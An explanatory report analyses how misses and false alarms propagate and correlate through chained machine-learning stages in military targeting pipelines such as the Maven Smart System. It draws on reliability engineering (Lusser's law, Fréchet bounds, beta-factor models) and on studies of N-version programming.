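# How errors spread through chained detection, classification and prioritization models in military targeting

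## What does a targeting pipeline chain together, and what counts as an error?

Military targeting means finding things an armed force may attack, choosing among them and assigning weapons to them. The US military now does much of the early part of this work with software that combines several narrow machine-learning models. One model finds objects in sensor data, another labels each object, a third ranks the labelled objects by priority, and a person checks the results. A chain like this is called a pipeline, and each step in it is a stage. Each stage normally receives only the previous stage's output, including any mistakes.

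Military writers call the sequence from noticing a target to striking it the "kill chain", and it predates the models. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, Johnson, Green and colleagues split the naval version into 28 functions, including initial detection, classification, track generation and prioritization. They write that an interruption at any stage can break the process, and that a function can also add its own uncertainty to the uncertainty it receives. Added uncertainty is harder to notice than a break because the chain still produces a target list, which looks like any other even when it contains a mistake.

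### One truck, from sensor to list

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher mounted on a truck, parked beside a road. (The numbers that follow are invented, but the steps are typical.)

The camera turns the scene into frames of about two million pixels each. From several kilometres away, the truck might fill 800 of those pixels. Some information is lost before any model runs, such as whatever a camouflage net covered and the fine detail that video compression removed.

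The detection model scores a large number of candidate rectangles in each frame, and the software keeps those that clear a threshold an engineer or operator chose in advance. For the truck, it returns the position of a box and a confidence score of 0.62. The software discards the rest, so if the threshold is 0.5, later stages receive no record of a rectangle that scored 0.49. It also merges boxes that overlap heavily, on the assumption that they are duplicates, so two trucks parked bumper to bumper can come out as one.

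Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one object with an identity number, a position and a speed. A common kind of rule opens a track only when boxes appear in roughly the same place in, say, three frames out of five. Around this point the software may also combine the camera's track with data from other sensors, such as a radar return or an intercepted radio signal. The output is one record per object, which leaves out the alternative pairings that the tracker rejected and often any disagreement between sensors. If the camera scored the truck at 0.62 and the radar registered nothing, the combined record may hold a single number that shows neither fact.

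Classification usually works on a small image cut out around the box. It returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as 0.55 for launcher, 0.35 for cargo truck and 0.10 for bus. In the most common design the scores must add up to one, so if the list has no entry for water tankers, a water tanker still gets the nearest available label, sometimes with a high score. Cropping also removes the surroundings, which might have shown people queuing with jerrycans. Many designs pass on only the top label, so the next stage receives "launcher" without the scores showing that the vehicle could well be a cargo truck.

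Prioritization combines the labelled records with location, time and the commander's stated priorities, and returns an ordered list. The truck comes fourth. The list does not show whether the truck nearly ranked third or nearly received a different label. When reviewers run out of time, the objects they haven't reached drop out in practice, even if the software never deletes them.

A human reviewer then receives a box on a screen, a label and a place in the queue, and returns a yes, a no or a corrected label. US doctrine calls for more than this before a strike. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) lists positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. Unlike the models in this chain, a reviewer can also go back to the original video, if the interface allows it and there is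 time. But reviewers do this for objects on the list. Nobody reopens the footage of the rectangle that scored 0.49, because it doesn't appear on the screen.

Real systems don't always follow this sequence. Many detectors produce the box and the label in one pass, and Johnson and colleagues put classification before track generation, while noting that the functions overlap and repeat. The order affects which information is lost first, but every hand-over still replaces a detailed record with a less detailed one.

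### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A miss is a real target that a stage fails to pass on. A false alarm is an object that is not a target but that the stage passes on as one. To count them, testers need a set of cases where they already have the right answers. They then sort the results into a small table called a confusion matrix. Here is one for a model that examined 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 were launchers, with the threshold at 0.5:

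| | Passed on as a target | Not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers (20) | 18 | 2 misses |
| Other vehicles (980) | 49 false alarms | 931 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the model passes on, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of objects passed on that are real targets, here 18 out of 67, or 27%. Both figures describe the same model on the same afternoon, so an accurate report of its performance can sound favorable or unfavorable depending on which figure it quotes.

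Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading here because a program that never flags anything would score 98%, higher than the model's 94.9%.

The reason is the base rate, the share of objects in view that are real targets, which is 2% in this example. When real targets are rare, even a small error rate on ordinary vehicles can produce more false alarms than there are targets. At a military depot where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the same model with the same error rates would pass 450 launchers and 25 other vehicles to the next stage, for a precision of 95%. Precision measured on a test range is therefore a poor guide to precision in a city, unless the mix of objects is similar.

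Operators can also move the threshold. Back on the original 1,000 vehicles, the results might run like this:

| Threshold | Launchers passed on | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 196 | 95% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 49 | 90% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 10 | 60% | 55% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches one more launcher but adds 147 false alarms. Raising it to 0.8 removes 39 false alarms but misses six more launchers. As long as some ordinary vehicles score higher than some launchers, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so the choice depends on which kind does more harm. In a pipeline, a team that sets a low detector threshold to avoid missing targets also passes more false alarms to the classifier.

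Classification normally has more than two labels, and its confusion matrix has a row and a column for each. This makes "error" harder to define. If the classifier labels a launcher as a tank, the matrix records a mistake, but a real target still goes forward, with the wrong label and perhaps the wrong priority. If it labels a launcher as a bus, the target is missed. If testers score the classifier only on what the detector passes to it, its matrix excludes any launcher the detector missed. A classification recall of 90% would then mean 90% of the launchers that reached the classifier.

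Whether something is a "real target" also depends on more than how it looks. The 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army unit that did much to develop the Maven Smart System, practises a sequence described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024): find potential targets, identify them, locate them, filter down to the lawful valid ones, prioritize those, assign them to firing units, and fire. Filtering for lawfulness is separate from identification because a classifier can correctly label a vehicle as a truck when the truck is carrying flour. A test set that counts every correctly labelled truck as a success will not register the flour truck as an error.

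### Primary and propagated errors

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, call an error primary if a stage makes it despite correct input, and propagated if wrong input causes it. A count of wrong outputs does not distinguish the two. The paper studies self-driving cars in simulation, but the structure is similar to the pipeline above. A camera and a laser scanner feed two object detectors, and a later stage combines the detectors' outputs to work out where things are on the road. If a detector misses the car ahead in a clean camera image, the error is primary. If it misses the car because the image is full of noise, the error is propagated and may cause a wrong position estimate in the next stage.

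Whether an error counts as propagated or as a stage's own depends on where the pipeline begins. Pan and colleagues treat image capture as a stage, so they count a miss caused by fog as propagated. Someone who starts the pipeline at the detector would count the same miss as the detector's own error and assign the repair to a different team.

In practice the two are difficult to tell apart, because a wrong output doesn't show where the error began. An upstream error also makes a downstream one more likely, but not certain. Pan and colleagues add that most public reliability data covers either a single component or a whole vehicle and doesn't record the connections between stages. So they generated data that includes those connections by injecting faults into a simulator, deleting laser points or adding noise to images at chosen moments.

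Later stages of the chain can remove an error or amplify it. Suppose the detector mistakes a shed roof for a vehicle and draws a box around it. If the box appears in only one frame, the three-out-of-five rule drops it. If the shadows stay still and the box keeps reappearing, the tracker amplifies the error by turning a momentary mistake into a steady track with an identity number and a history. Amplification can be worse when the launcher and a bus pass under the same bridge and the tracker swaps their identity numbers. The launcher's label, history and place on the list then follow the bus, even though the detector and the classifier both worked correctly.

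Correcting an error requires information that the faulty stage lacked. This information usually comes from a second sensor working in parallel. Pan and colleagues describe placing modules side by side in a stage so that one can compensate when another fails. For example, radar can detect a truck that the camera missed under its net. A reviewer who opens the video can also change "launcher" back to "cargo truck".

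Any later stage can reject a false alarm, but a missed object gives those stages nothing to examine. However good the later stages are, the object can be recovered only through a parallel sensor, another look by the same sensor or a return to the raw data.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented fielded system of this kind is the American Maven Smart System (MSS), a software platform with the data company Palantir as its main integrator. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to have models scan drone video and alert analysts when something of interest appeared. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of the platform, which has counterparts to most of the stages above. Computer-vision models find and label possible targets in live satellite or drone feeds, and the results appear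 in yellow boxes on the user's screen. The platform puts them on one map together with other sources. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. People validate the labels. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a given strike, and the user can order the strike and watch the result without leaving the platform.

That algorithm ranks weapons for a target, not the targets themselves. There is less public evidence on how targets are ranked. Kane and Chaudhry write that on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, inside MSS to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. The ranking method is not public.

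The models also come from more than one company. Probasco counted at least 21 private software and AI companies in the development effort, and her interviews suggested there may have been as many as 70. She also describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

Use of the Maven Smart System has spread fast. A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every US combatant command had it by March (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*), and NATO's version reached full operational capability in June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its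 commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard was pursuing it in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The user count is a poor guide to how many people work on targets, because the platform has expanded into logistics, force readiness and budgeting data (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The strike count is more informative, at 13,000 targets in 38 days over Iran, or about 340 a day.

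Public sources give little information about error rates. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee that advanced AI sifts large datasets faster than any analyst alone and "often more accurately", but gave no figure for accuracy. CSIS likewise writes that MSS can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor, but its performance figures cover only speed, output and staffing. The latest public accuracy test of Maven's object identification dates from 2024, and Kane and Chaudhry conclude that no one inside or outside the program can say how many identifications were correct in the Iran campaign. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that leaders of the House Armed Services Committee lacked a clear picture of how the military was using AI in that war.

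Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Probasco says the details of a system in operational use are not appropriate to publish. But to work out how errors move through the system, an outsider would need the details that are missing: the recall and precision of each stage, the thresholds, the share of detections that a reviewer rejects, and whether a confidence score is passed from the yellow box to the person who approves the strike.

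## How reliable is a chain whose parts are each reliable?

Suppose the Pentagon published the missing figures for Maven, and every stage had a recall of 95%. Detection, tracking, classification, prioritization and human review would each pass on 95 of every 100 real targets that reached it, which sounds good for any single stage.

Each of the five stages keeps 95% of the launchers it receives. Out of 1,000 launchers, detection passes on 950, tracking about 903, classification 857, prioritization 815 and review 774. End-to-end recall is therefore 77%, so the pipeline loses almost a quarter of the launchers.

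Components are "in series" when the whole works only if every component works. The reliability of the whole is then R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where each r is the reliability of one component. For misses, a pipeline is in series because a launcher appears in the final output only if every stage passes it on. "Reliability" here therefore means recall. Precision needs a different calculation, given below.

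### Lusser's law

Engineers call this rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb in World War II. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) says that the first ten V-1s all failed even though the builders had tried to use high-quality parts, and that Lusser came in as a consultant and worked out why. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) credits the underlying idea to Erich Pieruschka, who reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. Both accounts wrongly put Wernher von Braun in charge of the V-1, which makes their history a little doubtful but doesn't affect the arithmetic. Von Braun ran the rival V-2 program, and Lusser was one of the V-1's designers.

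The rule mattered for missiles because they have so many parts. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components only 5% of the time. Carhart also calculated that if the armed forces will tolerate a 5% failure rate in a missile with five major components, each component may fail only about 1% of the time. Likewise, for 95% of launchers to make it through the five-stage pipeline, each stage needs a recall of about 99%.

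A targeting pipeline has far fewer stages than a missile has components, so its reliability won't collapse as it does in Carhart's example. Five or six stages that are each 95% reliable reduce overall reliability moderately, and a buyer can calculate the loss in advance.

### What if the stages don't fail independently?

Multiplying the scores takes tracking's 95%, which is a score for launchers in general, and applies it to the launchers that the detector found. That is valid only if being found by the detector makes a launcher neither more nor less likely to survive tracking, a condition statisticians call independence. The Department of Defense handbook says independence is "usually the case for most practical purposes". But Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, count the idea that analysts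 can ignore dependence among the "pernicious myths" of their field, and point out that a single cause, such as a fire or a flood, can disable several components at once.

The number of launchers that get through a chain depends on how much the stages' errors overlap. Suppose 100 launchers enter a five-stage chain, and each stage would lose five of them if it saw all 100. If each stage would lose a different five, 75 get through. If all the stages would lose the same five, 95 get through. Any other overlap gives a result between 75 and 95, which limits how far wrong an assumption about the overlap can be.

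These limits are the Fréchet bounds, which Ferson and colleagues trace to a 1935 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n components in series, the lower bound is the sum of their reliabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that comes out negative. The upper bound is the reliability of the worst component, which is the old saying about a chain and its weakest link. Here is end-to-end recall for a few chains:

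| Chain | Lower bound | Independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stages at 99% | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |
| 5 stages at 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 stages at 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 5 stages at 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |

When five stages each have 95% recall, dependence between them can pull the chain's recall only about two points below the product of the stage rates, but it can push it almost 18 points above. Recall can fall further below the product when the chain is longer or the stages are worse, so this asymmetry holds for the kind of pipeline a vendor would describe as reliable, but not for every pipeline.

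The lower bound is also unlikely, because it requires each stage to fail only on launchers that all the others handle well. Failures more often overlap. A launcher under a camouflage net, for example, is hard for both the detector and the classifier. PTC's *Product Rule*, part of the software company's guide to reliability calculations, describes the same effect in mechanical parts. If two equally strong parts suffer the same shock, they will probably both break or both survive, so a system that needs both is more reliable than the product rule predicts. The 77% figure is therefore more likely to underestimate recall than to overestimate it, provided that the 95% scores are right.

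That last condition is usually the one that fails. If a chain of five stages, each rated at 95% recall, found only half the launchers in the field, dependence between the stages' errors could not explain the shortfall. At least one stage must have a recall well below 95% on those launchers.

### Scores from the wrong targets

An old but unusually clear example of this comes from Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes a three-stage system for finding vehicles in radar images and reports the output of every stage. A prescreener picked out bright spots. A discriminator then measured the texture of each spot to throw out trees and other natural clutter. A classifier compared what was left with stored radar images of a tank, an armored personnel carrier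 and a howitzer, and rejected anything that matched none of them well enough.

The team tuned the system on 177 vehicles without camouflage and set the thresholds so that each of the three stages had 100% recall on them. The product rule therefore gives 100% recall for the whole chain. The Fréchet bounds don't help either, since both are also 100%.

Then the team ran 162 vehicles under radar camouflage through the same stages. The prescreener found 82% of them, 75% were left after the discriminator, and 70% remained at the end. The 30-point shortfall arose because these targets differed from the ones used to score the stages, not because of the links between stages. Novak and colleagues labelled the perfect scores as results on training data, but a reader could not have predicted the 70% from those scores alone.

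The same data show how to multiply the stages' success rates without assuming independence. The discriminator passed 75 of every 82 camouflaged vehicles it received, or 91%, and the classifier passed 70 of every 75, or 93%. Then 82% × 91% × 93% gives 70%, however the errors are related, because each figure describes the vehicles that the previous stage actually passed on. But testing the stages separately can't produce these figures. They come only from running the whole chain, which also measures the overall rate directly.

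These figures don't travel well either. The 93% came from images that combined three radar polarizations. When the team repeated the test with a single polarization, and adjusted the stages to produce the same number of false alarms as before, the prescreener found 65% of the camouflaged vehicles and the discriminator kept 88% of those. The classifier kept only 42% of what it received. End-to-end recall dropped from 70% to 24%, with most of the damage at the last stage. (What a stage does with another model's flawed output, as opposed to a worse image, is a separate problem for a later section.)

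The 70% is the share of camouflaged vehicles that the system called a target, whether or not it identified the type correctly. It got the type right for 85% of those, so it correctly labeled about 60% of the camouflaged vehicles. The 60% is the more relevant figure if a commander wants howitzers hit before personnel carriers.

### 10,000 objects and 100 launchers

So far the sums have covered only real targets. False alarms need a second calculation, and a small invented example is enough to show it. A drone surveys an area with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. To keep the arithmetic short, the pipeline has only two stages:

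- The detector flags 95% of launchers and 10% of everything else.
- The classifier accepts 95% of the launchers it receives and 5% of everything else it receives.

Each object the classifier accepts becomes a nomination, a proposal to treat it as a target. We assume for now that the two models make errors independently.

| | Launchers | Other objects | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
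| After the detector | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| After the classifier | 90 | 50 | 65% |

The exact figures in the last row are 90.25 and 49.5. Recall is 90%, as the product rule predicts from 95% × 95%. Precision is 65%, so about one nomination in three is not a launcher. No stage score in the example is close to 65%, and multiplying the 95% scores together does not give that figure.

The product rule does not work for accuracy, which is already misleading for a single model. The pipeline misses about 10 launchers and nominates about 50 other objects, so its accuracy is about 99.4%. The detector correctly labels about 90% of the objects it examines, and the classifier about 95% of the objects it receives. Multiplying the two gives only 86%. The rule fails because it counts every component error as a system error, whereas the classifier here rejects 940 of the detector's 990 false alarms. Anyone who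 multiplies stage scores has to check first what they measure, because the method works for recall but not for accuracy.

### Ten launchers instead of a hundred

If the same drone, with the same two models, flies over an area where only 10 of the 10,000 objects are launchers, the detector flags an average of 9.5 launchers and 999 other objects. The classifier then accepts 9 of those launchers and 50 of the other objects. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops from 65% to 15%, even though neither model has become worse.

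| Launchers among 10,000 objects | True nominations | False nominations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 903 | 45 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 50 | 90% | 65% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 90% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 90% | 2% |

The military depot showed this base-rate effect for one model. For a chain, the effect is easiest to follow in odds. In the area with 100 launchers, the odds that a random object is a launcher are 1 to 99. The detector is 9.5 times as likely to flag a launcher as another object (95% against 10%), so the odds for a flagged object are 9.5 to 99. The classifier is 19 times as likely to label a launcher as a launcher as it is to give another object that label (95% against 5%), which brings the odds to about 180 to 99, a probability of 65%. With 10 launchers, the odds start at 1 to 999 and finish at about 180 to 999, a probability of 15%.

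The two models together improve the odds by a factor of 180 in either area, but the starting odds depend on the area. To get back to 65% precision in the second area, the engineers would need about another factor of ten, for instance from a classifier that accepts 0.5% of ordinary objects instead of 5%. In wartime, nobody may know the starting odds in advance, because finding them is often the purpose of the search.

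Real targets can be much rarer than this. Cannaday (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, searched about 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China that contained 16 such sites. At the Lincoln Laboratory system's final rate of about 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre, an area this size would produce about 27,000 false alarms. The comparison is rough, since a missile site is much bigger than a howitzer and the sensors may differ, but at that rate even a system that found all 16 sites would be right less than once in every 1,000 nominations.

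### What the second stage is good for

An extra filter can improve a pipeline's precision, even though Lusser's law might suggest that every added stage makes the pipeline worse. In the running example, the classifier raised precision from 9% to 65%. An extra filter can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, and here the classifier rejected five launchers. The gain in precision is well worth that loss if a false nomination could mean a strike on a bus.

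This is because a launcher is lost if *either* model fails on it, but a bus becomes a nomination only if *both* models fail. For false alarms, the two stages therefore act as backups for each other, an arrangement engineers call parallel or redundant, and their failure rates multiply. Carhart's example was a missile guidance system that fails a quarter of the time. If a second such system takes over when the first fails, the pair fails only a sixteenth of the time. In the running example, only 10% × 5% = 0.5% of ordinary objects get through.

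The Lincoln Laboratory system ran three stages in sequence on real images. Its prescreener produced about 30 false alarms per square kilometre, which the discriminator cut to 3 and the classifier to 0.3. Over the same two steps, recall on camouflaged vehicles fell from 82% to 70%. Losing 12 points of recall for a hundredfold drop in false alarms seems worthwhile, but the test covered only five square kilometres of background, so the 0.3 figure is based on one or two false alarms.

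Novak and colleagues deliberately set the prescreener's threshold low and accepted many false alarms, because the later stages had better information for removing them. Raising the threshold would also have removed false alarms, but it would have lowered recall. To save computing time, the prescreener worked on a coarse version of the image, with a resolution of one metre. The discriminator and classifier looked at the selected patches at a resolution of one foot. A second stage that scored the same pixels in the same way would add very little.

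Cannaday got an even better tradeoff by using neural networks to detect the smaller objects that make up a missile site as well as the site itself. Software then combined detections that lay close together. This cut the error rate by more than 85% and still found every site. The test covered only sixteen sites, and the method needs targets with recognizable parts in a recognizable arrangement, which a lone truck doesn't have. But the result shows that an extra model need not reduce recall if its output is added to the other evidence instead of used as another filter that detections must pass.

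The independence assumption becomes dangerous when components are redundant. In the Department of Defense handbook's example, five parallel components, each 99% reliable, would all fail together once in ten billion times. If whatever breaks one breaks all five, they fail together once in a hundred times. PTC makes the same point about its two parts under a shared shock, where overlapping failures make a series system more reliable but a redundant one less reliable. In the running example, the Fréchet bounds let recall vary only between 90% and 95%, but they allow anything from zero to 495 false nominations. The figure of 50 holds only if the objects that fool the detector are no more likely than any others to fool the classifier.

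## Why do separate models and sensors make the same mistakes?

An object that fools the detector is more likely than most to fool the classifier as well. When a detector is looking for rocket launchers, its false alarms are mostly things that resemble one, such as a truck carrying pipes or a crane with its boom folded down, and the classifier has to classify these lookalikes from the same pixels. Image models also tend to repeat the same mix-ups. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) describes tests on closely related categories, such as species of bird, in which the top 100 confusions from one set of images accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes on another.

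The estimate of about 50 false nominations in the survey of 10,000 objects, 100 of them launchers, assumed that the classifier accepts 5% of the detector's 990 false alarms. If testers measured that 5% on ordinary objects in general, the classifier could accept a larger share of the false alarms, because these are objects that look like launchers. If it accepts 20% of them, there are 198 false nominations, and precision falls from 65% to 31%. The classifier would still accept 5% of ordinary objects overall if it accepted about 3% of the 8,910 that the detector ignored. In the worst case, all 495 ordinary objects that the classifier would accept are among the detector's false alarms.

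| Share of the detector's false alarms that the classifier accepts | False nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 50 | 65% |
| 20% | 198 | 31% |
| 50% (complete overlap) | 495 | 15% |

Both models have the same overall scores in every row, so a buyer with only the two test reports couldn't tell which row to expect.

### Where shared errors come from

Reliability engineers call the single event or condition behind several failures a "common cause", and a targeting pipeline has plenty of candidates:

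- The detector and the classifier usually work on the same image, so a blurred frame or an awkward shadow affects both.
- Fog degrades a camera and a laser scanner together, which makes the scanner a poor backup on the day the camera needs one.
- A decoy can carry metal foil and a heater as well as a painted rocket tube, and so mislead a camera, a radar and a thermal sensor at once.
- Developers may train both models on the same images. If those images include no water tankers, neither model has learned to tell a tanker from a launcher.
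- Many developers start from a pretrained network, a general-purpose image model that someone else has already trained on a huge number of pictures. Any visual detail that this network discards is missing from every model built on it.
- Annotators may have marked some water tankers as launchers. Every model that learns from their labels picks up the mistake, and if they labelled the test images too, the mistake counts as a correct answer.
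- A database may list a building as a barracks years after it became a clinic. The ranking model, the map on the reviewer's screen and the estimate of civilian harm can all rely on that entry.

Decoys are a special problem because the enemy who designs them is trying to fool every sensor, whereas fog obscures launchers and buses alike.

### Some cases are harder than others

Two programs can fail together even if their makers share only the problem. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to get very reliable software through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes how this scheme performs when some inputs are harder than others.

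Imagine all the programs that different teams might write for the job, and let θ be the share of them that would fail on a given input. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors. Later work, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, speaks of an input's difficulty. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ × θ. The average over all inputs is

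P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is its variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to the next. Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term.

The same calculation applies to image models. Suppose nine out of ten ordinary vehicles are easy to classify, and only 1% of the classifiers that developers might build would mistake one for a launcher. The other tenth are lookalikes that would each fool 41% of classifiers. The error rate averages 5% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%) and has a variance of 0.0144 across vehicles. Two such classifiers would then both be wrong on 0.0025 + 0.0144 = 1.69% of ordinary vehicles, almost seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. Among 10,000 ordinary vehicles, that means 169 joint false alarms instead of 25.

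The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. The effect can be small. In one of their examples, two coins each have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and 60% under another, and both come up tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. The gap gets large when errors are rare on average but concentrated in a few hard cases, as a good model's errors tend to be.

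Majority voting also helps less when some inputs are harder than others. For programs that each fail on about two inputs in 10,000, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a vote among five would cut failures more than 100,000-fold if the failures were independent. The cut was only about a hundredfold with a spread of difficulty that they considered reasonable but had to make up, because there was little data on it. When a case fools more than half of classifiers, adding voters makes the result worse. If a decoy fools 60% of classifiers, it fools a majority of three 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time.

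The formula assumes that both checks come from the same population of programs. A detector and a classifier are different kinds of model, so an object can be harder for one than for the other. The variance is then replaced by the covariance between the two models' difficulties, which is large when the same objects are hard for both. In the running example, both models would wrongly flag 0.5% of ordinary objects (10% × 5%) if their errors were independent, but they wrongly flag 2%, so the covariance is 0.015. For a camera and a radar, it could be close to zero or negative, because a wooden mock-up that looks perfect on video gives a weak radar return.

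### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers often use something cruder. The beta-factor model, which comes from the nuclear industry, assumes that a fixed share β of each component's failures comes from common causes, and that a common cause knocks out every redundant component at once. The remaining failures are independent. If one component fails with probability Q, then n identical components all fail with a probability of about

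βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

Suppose several sensors watch the same road, each misses 10% of launchers, and β is 10%:

| Sensors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The second sensor helps a lot and the third a little. After that, about 1% of launchers still get past all the sensors, however many the army buys, because extra sensors don't reduce βQ. Replacing a second camera with a radar might reduce βQ, since it lowers β.

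β is hard to estimate for a new system because the estimate has to come from records of joint failures, and there are few of those. The model also assumes that a shared cause makes every sensor fail, although a camouflage net might defeat only two out of three. Eckhardt and Lee had a similar objection to an earlier model of software failures. They doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe how much failures overlap when the overlap changes with the input.

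### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

The best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently used a weapons problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from one specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether they came from a threat that justified launching an interceptor.

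The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Each got a different 200, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected if failures were independent at 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

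About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but can fail when the computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and overlooked 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed both faults to a poor grasp of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to the specification. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so copying is an unlikely explanation.

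Supporters of N-version programming objected to this, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming with too little testing, on a problem too small to allow much diversity. They said that in a UCLA study with stricter procedures, only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 removed before acceptance.

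In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Two different faults can make separate programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA study that had reached the same conclusion as theirs, using 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's.

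Knight and Leveson clearly had the better case on independence. Their critics were right that one small student exercise can't show how much failures overlap in other software, but Knight and Leveson had already conceded this in the original paper. Voting still reduced the average failure rate in their experiment, from 0.07% of inputs for a single program to 0.004% for a group of three.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Five coding tools produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs took the same shortcut, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

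Voting helped here too. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. A vote can remove a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share.

### How much do vision models' errors overlap?

Image models fail for different reasons than hand-written programs, so their shared errors have to be measured separately. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted the misses and false alarms that each pair had in common. Two detectors from the same family, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, were both wrong on 14.5% of objects. Pairing YOLOv8n with FCOS, a detector of a different design, lowered this to 7.8%. The same data imply that independent errors would have coincided on at most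 3.6% of objects for the first pair and 3.0% for the second. The two YOLO models therefore shared about three quarters of their errors, and the mixed pair shared almost half.

Using different models reduced shared errors more than using different viewpoints. When five detectors processed images from one camera, all five were wrong on 4.4% of objects. When one detector processed images from five cameras, it was wrong in every view on 9.7% of objects. The cameras were only 30 centimetres apart, however, so this is a weak test of viewpoint. These figures also assume that the system picks the right answer whenever at least one output is correct. With the voting rules that Nagao and Machida tried, adding cameras made the combined output less accurate.

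Whether models make the same mistakes seems to depend a good deal on their design. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types of model on the same small set of photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other types. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports something similar for software that spots AI-generated images. Two detectors with the same design but different training disagreed on 14% of images, compared with 34% for the average pair. The paper therefore describes its system of five detectors as three.

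Training data can still cause shared mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) sets out conditions under which models trained on one sample all make the same errors because of gaps in that sample. Under those conditions, retraining on the same sample helps very little, and only more data reduces the errors the models share.

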